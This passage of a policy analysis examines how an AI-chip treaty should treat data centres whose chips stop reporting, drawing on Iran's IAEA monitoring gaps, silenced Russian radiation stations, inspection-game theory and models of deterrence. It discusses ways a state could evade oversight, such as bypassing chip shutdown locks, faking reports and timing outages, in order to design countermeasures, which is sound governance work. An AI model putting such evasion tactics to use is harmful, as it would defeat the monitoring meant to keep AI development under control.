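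Iran agreed on 12 September to let inspectors service the equipment and replace the memory cards. The used cards would stay in Iran under the seals of both the IAEA and Iran's atomic energy organisation. Inspectors did the work from 20 to 22 September at every necessary site except Karaj, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran does not abide by agreement on monitoring equipment*. Iran's envoy said the agreement did not cover Karaj, which was "still under security and judicial investigations" (quoted in EA WorldView, 2021). The investigations were a plausible reason to restrict access after an explosion, but a less persuasive reason to leave the workshop without cameras if production restarted, which the IAEA (2021) had asked Iran to avoid.

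In June 2022 the IAEA concluded that it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge about Iran's production of rotor tubes and bellows, two important centrifuge parts, since February 2021. If Iran returned to the 2015 agreement and declared how many parts it had made, the agency could still check that the figures were consistent with all the information it had, including the remaining recordings (IAEA, 2022). A chip treaty could likewise use incomplete logs to test a state's account, even when they cannot prove it.

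On 8 June 2022, Iran told the IAEA that it would remove the extra equipment, including 27 cameras. About 40 cameras required by the basic safeguards agreement stayed in place. Murphy (2022) reported that inspectors took down cameras in Tehran and Isfahan the next day and left them, with their data, in storage under IAEA seal. Grossi said the chance of reconstructing the record was now "very, very small", according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Until then, the agency had been waiting for recordings that mostly existed, but the removed cameras would have no recordings of the period afterwards.

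At Karaj, one event destroyed a camera and apparently its stored footage, so a data centre should keep a second copy of its logs in another building. Iran also held the recordings and, despite the seals, could refuse to release them. A chip treaty should therefore set a date for delivering stored logs rather than leave delivery to a later political agreement.

### Iran's nuclear material after the 2025 attacks

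A larger gap opened on 13 June 2025, when Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but in November Iran declared the agreement terminated.

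In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), dated 4 June 2026, the agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the attacks began. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. The agency based its estimate on Iran's declarations, earlier inspections and the plants' past operating records. It could give no information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. It also could not say how many centrifuges Iran had, because it had had no access to the centrifuge workshops since February 2021.

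Satellite images showed the IAEA regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium, and in February 2026 the agency asked to inspect the tunnels. It did not conclude that the vehicles had removed any uranium. Iran replied that the tunnels had been illegally attacked. It had already called normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" in those conditions.

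When the IAEA circulated its latest report on 13 November 2026, it still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan, or whether the plant contained nuclear material, and it was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day the attacks began. New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 had stopped the agency's work in Iran again, and since then it had inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power station, most recently in September. The agency called the lack of information a "matter of proliferation concern" and encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

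Governments disagreed about who was responsible for the disruption to inspections. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state media outlet. Both sides are partly right, because the attacks interrupted the inspections and Iran's refusal has since kept them from resuming at the damaged sites. Iran says American threats still make inspections impossible. The four governments say the IAEA has repeatedly found no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out.

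The IAEA says it cannot verify what happened to the uranium, but it has not said that Iran diverted it to weapons. Its board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks and before the agency lost track of the inventory, because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. In the same resolution, the board found separately that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material". Iran's safeguards agreement allows such a finding without proof that any material is missing.

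In September 2026 the four governments proposed a resolution to complete the next step that the IAEA's statute requires after a finding of non-compliance. They said in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026) that the board had postponed this step for more than a year to give Iran more opportunities to cooperate. A chip treaty could not allow such a long delay, because 10,000 H100s that had stopped reporting could perform 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours.

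Uranium is also easier to account for after a silence than computation is. If inspectors return to Iran, they can weigh the uranium there and compare it with the 2025 estimate. Chips look the same after a training run as before, and the state can copy the resulting model to a drive and hide it. If the logs and meter readings are gone, later inspectors may have nothing to measure.

### Russian radiation monitors after the Nyonoksa explosion

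On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels. Russia operates several stations that test the air for radioactive particles and send the data to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). The two nearest, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting on 10 August, followed by Bilibino and Zalesovo on 13 August.

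*Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast* (Gordon, 2019) reports that the CTBTO immediately contacted the operators of the Dubna and Kirov stations. The Fiji Times reported that Russian officials said the stations had "communication and network issues". The Kremlin said there was nothing to worry about.

The timing made many observers suspicious. A simulation published by Lassina Zerbo, the head of the CTBTO, showed a possible plume from the explosion reaching Dubna on 10 August, Kirov on 11 August and Zalesovo on 13 August. Each of the three stations stopped transmitting within a day of the plume's simulated arrival. Bilibino, in the far east of Siberia, fits this pattern less well because it was outside the area shown in the simulation.

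*The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), a guest post, examines how likely so many breakdowns were. Russia had seven such detectors, according to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019). If each was out of service 5% of the time and they failed independently, at least four would be down together only about once in 5,000 checks. These odds make four separate breakdowns implausible, but they don't rule out a shared fault. Russia blamed the network, and a network fault could silence several stations at once. A record of the network's operation might have shown whether that happened.

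Russia's legal duty to transmit was weak, so its transmissions were voluntary in practice. It had ratified the test-ban treaty in 2000, but the treaty was not in force because other states with nuclear technology had not ratified it, according to The Moscow Times' *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors Went Silent Following Rocket Explosion* (2019). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought Russia probably wanted to hide details of a missile engine, but he told the Wall Street Journal that this was "not a legitimate reason" to cut off the data, The Moscow Times reported. The stations exist to detect nuclear test explosions, and the accident was not one, so Russia may have considered the data outside the CTBTO's remit.

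Outsiders learned something about the accident without data from the silent stations. According to Bellona, four international stations had detected an event that coincided with the explosion. Later in August, according to the University of Vienna (2019), data on fission isotopes, which nuclear reactions produce, pointed to a reactor accident. This evidence did not show why the silent stations had stopped transmitting.

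By 20 August the CTBTO had reported that Bilibino was working again, along with Peleduy, which it had not listed among the original four. Anne Pellegrino, an expert at the James Martin Center in California, told DW that the silent stations had probably kept recording without sending their measurements. If so, Russia could have supplied the missing measurements later, though the CTBTO would have needed a way to check that nobody had edited them.

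In public, the CTBTO treated the silences as technical problems and worked with the operators to restore the data. It did not accuse Russia of tampering. This was sensible, because it had no proof and depended on Russian cooperation. Some of the stations soon came back, but the response left the cause of the silences unresolved.

A chip treaty could rely less on outside evidence than a nuclear treaty can. Wind can carry radioactive particles to another country's detectors, but a training run gives off little more than heat, so meters and cameras at the site would have to be the second source of evidence.

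### Four possible findings

If a treaty allowed only two findings, "compliant" and "in violation", the monitoring body would have to guess which applied when records were lost. Four findings would cover the main cases.

| Finding | What the monitoring body has established | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Explained | Why the reports stopped, and that any unaccounted work was too small for a violation | Inspectors close the case and remove the verified hours from the site's total of unreported chip-hours |
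| Unexplained | The state has cooperated, but important records are missing | The missing hours stay in the total, and the site installs better backup records |
| Obstructed | The state has refused access or withheld records | The affected chips stay off, or under outside monitoring, until the state cooperates |
| Violation | Other evidence shows forbidden work | The treaty's penalties apply |

In the weekend example, a photograph of the broken cable would show why the reports stopped, but the finding could be "explained" only if the counters, logs or reruns also accounted for enough of the 600,000 chip-hours. If a fire had destroyed both the cable and the logs, the state might be blameless, but the finding would be "unexplained" because the chips could have trained a forbidden model before the fire reached them. The missing hours would still count towards the site's budget, but this would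 not be an accusation against the state.

"Obstructed" would cover a state that withheld logs it had, or kept inspectors out of a site that was safe to enter. The monitoring body would not have to show that the chips had done forbidden work. It would need a fixed deadline for access, and the finding should follow automatically when the deadline passes, because a vote could take as long as the IAEA board's. The treaty would also have to cover cases where war or a threat of attack keeps inspectors out. The state could then switch the chips off and let outside meters confirm it, without admitting anyone to the building.

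The finding could change as evidence arrives. A silence might begin as "unexplained", become "obstructed" when the state misses the deadline for handing over its logs, and end as "explained" when it delivers them and they match the meter readings. Iran's case shows why the treaty should judge the original interruption separately from what the state does afterwards. An attack by someone else can excuse the first missing report without excusing every later refusal to help rebuild the record.

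A violation should require evidence of forbidden work, such as a snapshot of a banned model, a counter reading far above the declared work, or testimony that other records support. Forged logs are harder to classify because they prove that someone tried to deceive the monitoring body, but not what the chips computed. A treaty could make forgery itself a violation, with a penalty severe enough that a state would gain little by forging a log instead of admitting to a forbidden training run.

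## How each rule changes the temptation to cause a blackout

A government thinking of stopping its own chips from reporting can work out beforehand what it would lose under the treaty's default rule. That depends on how much forbidden work the chips could do, whether they would keep running, and how likely other states are to punish it. The model below combines these factors in one inequality. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no treaty proposal uses it.

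### One blackout under three rules

Suppose a state causes a blackout of t hours. G(t) is the value to the state of the forbidden work its chips could do in that time, and c(t) is the value of the lawful work it gives up. Other states punish the blackout with probability d, at a cost to the state of L. Under a shutdown rule, e is the chance that the chips really stop. The state does better by leaving the reports running if

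(1 − e) × G(t) < d × L + c(t).

The data centre with 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours. In this example, the model it trains in that time is worth 100 to the state, the lawful work the state gives up is worth 2, and the penalty is 150. Informers or intercepted messages might expose the training run under any default rule, so d is at least 0.1. A presumption of violation raises d to 0.7, because other states then punish the silence itself. The shutdown takes effect as soon as the reports stop and works 95% of the time. The grace period lets the chips keep running for 72 hours.

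| Rule | e | d | Expected gain | Expected cost | Cost minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed shutdown | 0.95 | 0.1 | 5 | 17 | +12 |
| Presumed violation | 0 | 0.7 | 100 | 107 | +7 |
| Grace period | 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 17 | −83 |

A positive number in the last column means the state would be worse off causing a blackout. With these numbers, shutdown deters the state, the presumption barely does, and the grace period falls far short.

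The value assumed for lawful work is deliberately low. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost about $313 million. Spread over five years, that is roughly $7,100 an hour, or $200,000 for the whole blackout. The work is presumably worth more than the hardware it uses, but the loss would matter little to a government that badly wanted a forbidden model.

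The result for shutdown depends on licences expiring immediately. With the 48-hour licences in the earlier example, the state could finish its training run before any chip stopped, and the rule would deter it no better than the grace period. The result also depends on other states punishing a failed attempt. If they punished only forbidden work that took place, the expected penalty would fall from 15 to 0.75. An attempt with a 5% chance of success would then be worth making, because its expected gain of 5 would exceed its expected loss of 2.75.

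### Changing one number at a time

Each row of the next table changes one of the starting numbers and gives the new difference between cost and gain.

| Change | Shutdown | Presumed violation | Grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +12 | +7 | −83 |
| Shutdown works 80% of the time | −3 | +7 | −83 |
| Other states punish a presumed violation half the time | +12 | −23 | −83 |
| The forbidden model is worth 200 | +7 | −93 | −183 |
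| The penalty is 300 | +27 | +112 | −68 |
| The grace period lasts 4 hours | +12 | +7 | +1 |

The ranking of shutdown and presumption flips easily. If the chance that shutdown works falls below 90%, the presumption deters better, and below 83% shutdown no longer deters at all. The presumption also ranks first if the penalty rises above about 158. The presumption fails to deter if other states are less than about 65% likely to punish.

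A more valuable forbidden model increases the temptation to cause a blackout much more under the presumption than under shutdown. Under the presumption, the chips keep running, so the state gets the model's full value and the penalty has to outweigh all of it. A treaty that relied on a presumption would therefore need heavier penalties as AI became more useful. Lawful output cannot change the ranking of the rules in this analysis, because the state gives up the same amount of it under every rule.

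The last row assumes that a seventh of a training run is worth a seventh of the finished model. A state that can save its work after four hours and continue another day has little reason to stop after one gap.

### A bypass for the shutdown

The 95% in the model is an outsider's estimate. A government planning a blackout would know much more, because it could test ways to bypass the lock on a few of its own chips. If it had no working bypass, e would be close to 1 and the blackout would be pointless. If it had one, e would be close to 0, and the blackout would bring a gain of 100 against an expected loss of 17. Shutdown therefore gives a state a reason to spend up to 83 on finding a bypass, and more if it could use the bypass repeatedly.

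How dangerous this is depends on the kind of bypass. Aarne and Petrie expect cheating to be gradual and limited in scale if someone has to tamper with each chip by hand. But they find it hard to rule out a software or firmware flaw that would let a state unlock large numbers of chips very quickly. That possibility may also discourage states from joining, since each would have to trust that no rival had already found such a flaw.

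### Punishment on thin evidence

The presumption works only if a state believes that others will act on it. In the model, they have to punish about two-thirds of deliberate blackouts, but a deliberate blackout can look just like a broken switch. If they punished silences at that rate without telling the two apart, most of the punished silences could involve no violation, as in the earlier example where only 9% of silent chips were violating the treaty.

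Few governments would want to do that, because sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them and a false accusation could end the treaty. The United States, for example, protested about Soviet encryption for years before it gave up SALT II's limits. A state that expected such hesitation would assume that d was much lower than the treaty's text suggests. It could also encourage the hesitation by cutting its own cables during a storm, so that the blackout might look accidental. The presumption would probably deter small states more than the United States or China, because others can punish a small state with less harm to themselves.

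### Gaps inside the limit

Under a grace period, the obvious strategy is to resume reporting just before time runs out. With a 72-hour limit, the state in the example could train its model in 28 hours and have 44 left to clean up. With a four-hour limit, it could spread the training over seven separate gaps.

Whether seven gaps are riskier for the state than one depends on how others might find out. If each gap carried its own 10% chance of a penalty of 150, the expected penalty for all seven would be 105, enough to deter the state. But if the main danger were one informer who knew about the whole programme, the expected penalty would stay near 15 however many gaps there were.

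A state could also choose when its chips stop reporting. The best evidence that public bodies time outages this way comes from US air pollution monitoring. American state and local governments run the monitors that show whether they meet federal standards, and each monitor is typically allowed to miss up to 25% of its required samples in a quarter. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, asked whether monitors stopped reporting when officials expected dirty air. They started with a monitor in Jersey City that had stopped for 13 days in September 2013, during traffic jams caused by the deliberate closure of lanes to the George Washington Bridge. A federal investigation had attributed the outage to an equipment malfunction.

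Mu and colleagues compared the monitor's record with 21 pollution alerts the city issued between 2007 and 2014. The monitor normally collected data on 88% of days, but that rate fell by about a third on the day of an alert and the day before. To see whether chance could explain the pattern, they moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times. Over the whole week around each alert, only 1.4% of the random sets gave a difference as large as the real one. They then tested 1,359 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

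This does not prove intent at any one site. Federal officials suggested that local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance before bad air arrived. Mu and colleagues answered that such maintenance would have made the monitors miss the peaks they should have recorded. They also found the suspicious pattern more often in counties that were already breaking the standards, which had the most to gain from missing data.

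A monitoring body could run the same test on chips. It would list the dates when a state had most to gain from unobserved computing, such as the week after a large delivery of chips or the publication of a better training method, and check whether gaps in reporting clustered around them. The test needs many gaps, so it would work better against repeated small ones than against one long blackout.

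### Why inspections should be random

Visits to silent sites would raise the chance of punishment, but no monitoring body could visit all of them. Researchers study how to use a limited number of visits with inspection games, which are mathematical models of a contest between an inspector and someone who may break the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control work in the 1960s and describes later uses in auditing and environmental control.

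*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) explains the basic idea with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would pay and the checks would seem a waste of money, but if they stopped checking, nobody would pay. Neither pattern can last, so the solution is a mixed strategy, in which each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. The right share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that is 5%, because a fare dodger then expects to pay €3 in fines, the same as the fare. Avenhaus notes that the real checks were not purely random and that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time.

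The same reasoning gives the chance of detection a treaty needs to deter cheating. If a state gains 100 when cheating succeeds and loses 150 when it fails, a 40% chance of detection is enough to make it comply, according to Avenhaus's formula. The blackout model required about 65%, mainly because a caught state can keep a copy of the forbidden AI model, which reduces its net loss to about 50. Seizing the AI model before anyone could copy it would help deterrence about as much as raising the penalty from 150 to 250.

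In Avenhaus's arms control game, a false alarm harms the inspector as well as the accused state. An inspector who trusts the state would therefore rather not check, and the state can then cheat. This makes full compliance unstable if the inspector decides each time whether to check, but it becomes stable if the inspector announces a checking rule in advance and is credibly bound by it. This is a reason to write the probability of a visit to silent chips into the treaty, so that a monitoring body worried about embarrassing a powerful member could not lower it.

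A yearly quota of visits raises another problem, because the state can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector with m visits to spread over n periods and a state that may cheat several times. The state's largest reward may come at the end. In the paper's arms control example, that reward comes when the state has diverted enough nuclear material for a bomb. A forbidden training run split over several reporting gaps has the same structure.

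Suppose a site has 12 silences a year, the monitoring body has three visits, and the state plans to cheat once. If the penalty for being caught equals the gain from cheating, von Stengel's solution is to visit the first silence with 22% probability and adjust that probability as visits and silences are used up. The state can still expect to gain 55% of the value of a successful violation, so three visits are a weak deterrent without a serious penalty. If the penalty is ten times the gain, the probability of visiting the first silence falls to 9% and the state's expected gain falls to about 5%.

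If the inspector commits to this random schedule, von Stengel finds that the state obeys the rules as long as any visits remain. Once they run out, it cheats in every remaining period, up to the number of violations it wants. A treaty should therefore avoid a fixed quota of visits and have the monitoring body draw lots after every large silence to decide whether to inspect, so that the state can never be sure that no more visits will come. Von Stengel assumes that only a visit during the violation can reveal it. Surviving counters and logs would improve the monitoring body's chances, since inspectors could also read them later.

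Pollution data confirm that predictable checks can fail. Some American air monitors sample the air only once every six days, on a published schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air in monitored areas was significantly worse on the other five days. Pollution dropped briefly on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking air-quality standards.

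Inspectors also have to visit silent chips quickly. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses cases in which inspectors must detect a violation within a "critical time" for an agreement to serve its purpose. For 10,000 silent H100s and a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the critical time is 28 hours. An inspector who arrives a week later may find evidence for a penalty but cannot prevent the training run.

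### The flexHEG stability condition

A single blackout matters most if it begins a wider attempt to win a race for advanced AI. Aarne and Petrie model the decision to make such an attempt in their report on flexHEG, the proposed monitoring processors. In their model, two rival powers each choose whether to keep an AI agreement or secretly break it. Once either detects a violation by the other, both abandon the limits and race.

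Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and winning the race is worth U(W). Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both, such as a war or a loss of control over AI, which happens with probability P(doom). P(W|D) is the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins the race that follows. Neither side gains by breaking it if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The agreement is then stable if P(W|D) is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74, so a state would need odds of almost three to one in its favour before cheating made sense. They think that quick detection could make such odds very unlikely.

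Both inputs are guesses. The 10% rests partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The 1.5 is a compromise between two kinds of state. U(W) would be near 1 for states that care little about gains beyond what they have, and could be from 2 to 10 for states that value every extra resource equally. If U(W) is 2, the threshold falls to 0.56, and a state with only slightly better than even odds would be tempted. With U(W) still at 2, raising the chance of catastrophe to a third would bring the threshold back to about 0.75.

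If catastrophe is likely enough, even certain victory is not worth the risk. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at a P(doom) of 1 ÷ U(W), but their inequality gives 1 − 1 ÷ U(W). The two are equal only when U(W) is 2. With their value of 1.5, the threshold is 33%, not 67%.

### Slow reactions and the odds of winning

The default rule affects this condition through P(W|D). If the other side reacts at once, the two start the race roughly level and P(W|D) is close to 0.5. Every day of delay gives the cheating state a longer lead. For illustration, suppose each 30 days of undisturbed lead halve the other side's chance of winning. After t days,

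P(W|D) = 1 − 0.5 × 2^(−t/30).

| Delay before the other side reacts | P(W\|D) | Stable if winning is worth 1.5 (limit 0.74) | Stable if winning is worth 2 (limit 0.56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 days | 0.53 | Yes | Yes |
| 14 days | 0.64 | Yes | No |
| 30 days | 0.75 | No | No |
| 65 days | 0.89 | No | No |

The agreement becomes unstable after about 28 days in one case and 5 days in the other. The 30-day figure is arbitrary, and a much shorter lead could have the same effect if AI research speeds up.

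A three-day grace period does little harm by itself in this example. But inspecting the site, arguing about the evidence and agreeing on a response add to the delay, and can take far longer. The presumption removes the grace period but doesn't shorten the argument. Under shutdown, the delay hardly matters if the lock works. If the lock fails, the other side may believe the silent chips are off and not react at all, while its own chips remain restricted.

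Agreements that only monitor chips have a different weakness. Aarne and Petrie point out that both sides would still hold large numbers of unrestricted chips and could switch them to forbidden work immediately. That keeps P(W|D) near 0.5, but one detected violation could start a very fast and dangerous race, and so might a false alarm over a broken cable.

One weekend without reports would not normally decide such a race. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times what the 10,000 chips could do in 28 hours. The condition better fits a state planning a long programme of hidden work than one wanting a single extra training run.

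Aarne and Petrie describe several limits of their model. It treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe for everyone, although states would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in their example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. The model also implies that even a very large lead would not tempt a state if P(doom) were high enough. But a state that was far ahead could slow down and take more care, so the model somewhat overstates the stability of very weak agreements.

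Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that their model treats outcomes and actions as all or nothing, so any detected violation ends the agreement. Real states can do many suspicious things short of a full violation, such as refusing one inspection. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a more detailed model would overturn their main findings. But the simplification matters a great deal for silent chips, because a missing report is ambiguous and the other side can respond in many ways short of starting a race.

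### What the rules do to honest states

An honest state also adapts to the rule. Under the presumption in the blackout model, a 28-hour outage with no surviving records would carry an expected penalty of 105, equal to about 61 days of the site's lawful output. The state would pay almost that much to prevent one. Some of the money would buy useful backup links and meters, but much of it could go to equipment that adds very little. A rich country could afford this more easily than a poor one.

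Harsh rules also encourage people to hide faults. An engineer whose broken switch might bring sanctions on the country has a strong reason to fake a few hours of reports. An operator who fears that a shutdown will stop a hospital's computers might secretly keep a bypass for emergencies, and inspectors who found it could not easily tell it from one meant for cheating. Hidden faults also make chips look more reliable than they are, so the monitoring body would be too suspicious the next time a chip really stopped reporting.

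Some states would refuse to join. Aarne and Petrie treat joining as another round of the same game, in which the state that leads in AI begins with better odds. They write that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still join, given plausible values. In their own example, a state would join only if its chance of winning were no higher than 74%, but a state with an 80% chance would join if P(doom) were above about 17%. They add that the weaker side could offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

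The default rule can have the opposite effect. If wrongful shutdowns and penalties reduced the value of membership from 1 to 0.9, the limit in the example would fall from 0.74 to 0.67. A rule that is strict with honest states can therefore make an agreement less stable, even if it catches more cheating.

### Outage budgets

The budget of unreported chip-hours described earlier removes the advantage of splitting a blackout into short gaps, but a state could treat it as an allowance. If a site may use half the chip-hours needed for a training run before the chips that have stopped reporting must shut down, a dishonest state could spend all of those hours on forbidden work every year. In the model, the state would gain 50 from half a run and lose about 16, so it would still be tempted. The budget limits the damage, but a blackout remains profitable unless each unexplained hour also carries a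 penalty.

American power stations face such a penalty because they must report substitute values for missing hours. EPA (2021), the US environmental regulator, found that monitors at 3,963 generating units had missing or invalid data for only 0.6% of operating hours from 2015 to 2019. About 42% of those hours fell under the methods most likely to overstate emissions, so the harsh values are used in practice. This doesn't prove that the penalty caused the low rate, since the units may simply have good equipment. Still, the rate is far below the 25% that the air monitors studied by Mu and colleagues may miss without losing their standing.

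### Penalties that rise with repetition

Penalties that rise with each violation can be light for a first accident and still be severe for repeat offenders. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) studied American air pollution rules that impose high fines and closer supervision on repeat offenders. They modeled how plants decide whether to invest in cleaner equipment. They estimated that without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and that fines would have to rise by 519% to keep damage at the same level.

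For chips, the count should include only large outages that remain unexplained after an investigation. Suppose an honest site has three complete outages a year and loses its backup records in one of every ten. It would have two or more unexplained outages in about 4% of years, and three or more in only 0.4%. A treaty could respond to the first unexplained outage with better equipment, the second with on-site inspectors and the third with a heavy penalty, which would rarely fall on an honest operator. A state that needed seven unexplained outages to train a model would face the heavy penalty at the third.

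These percentages assume that the outages are independent. One faulty firmware version could cause three outages in a month, so the monitoring body should count outages with a proven common cause as one. It should also keep a national count, because a state could otherwise avoid a per-site limit by causing one outage at each site.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught in a small violation could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections. This would work well when chips repeatedly stop reporting, because the inspections would make another blackout harder to carry out and worse for the state, and the state could accept them without admitting guilt.

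### Lost output during a silence

Requiring silent chips to stop gives the operator a reason to repair them, but the lost output is too small a punishment to deter a deliberate blackout. In the model, the state's losses during the grace period would have to be 83 higher to deter one. If the treaty imposed that loss by ordering the site to stay off after each silence, the state would lose about 42 hours of work for every silent hour. An honest site with three four-hour outages a year would lose three weeks of output.

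A pause is much more useful for preventing the forbidden work itself. If cameras and meters could confirm that the chips were off during 90% of attempted blackouts, the expected gain under a grace period would fall from 100 to 10, below the expected loss of 17. The rule would then work like a shutdown, except that it would rely on outside equipment instead of a lock inside each chip. Honest operators would lose only the hours of the outage.

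### Random visits to silent chips

Suppose the chips may keep running during the grace period, and an inspector who visits has an 80% chance of finding forbidden work. If the inspector arrives after the training run has ended, then in the model the monitoring body has to send an inspector after about 77% of silences to deter the state. If the inspector arrives within 12 hours and stops the run, 54% is enough, because the state loses more than half of the training and also faces a penalty. Doubling the penalty to 300 reduces the figure to 26%.

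Visiting half of all large outages may be affordable. A country with 100 large sites and three complete outages a year at each would need about 160 visits a year. Inspectors would arrive after many of the outages had ended, but they could still read the counters and power meters. The monitoring body could visit scattered faults much less often, since a few chips that have stopped reporting can do little forbidden work.

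The choice of sites has to be unpredictable to both the state and the monitoring body's own staff, who might leak it. Each side could lodge a secret number before the month begins and reveal it after chips stop reporting. The two numbers together would decide whether inspectors go, so neither side could control the result alone. The visit would also have to follow automatically from the draw. If it needed a vote, a country that had deliberately stopped its own data centre from reporting would have a strong reason to vote against it.
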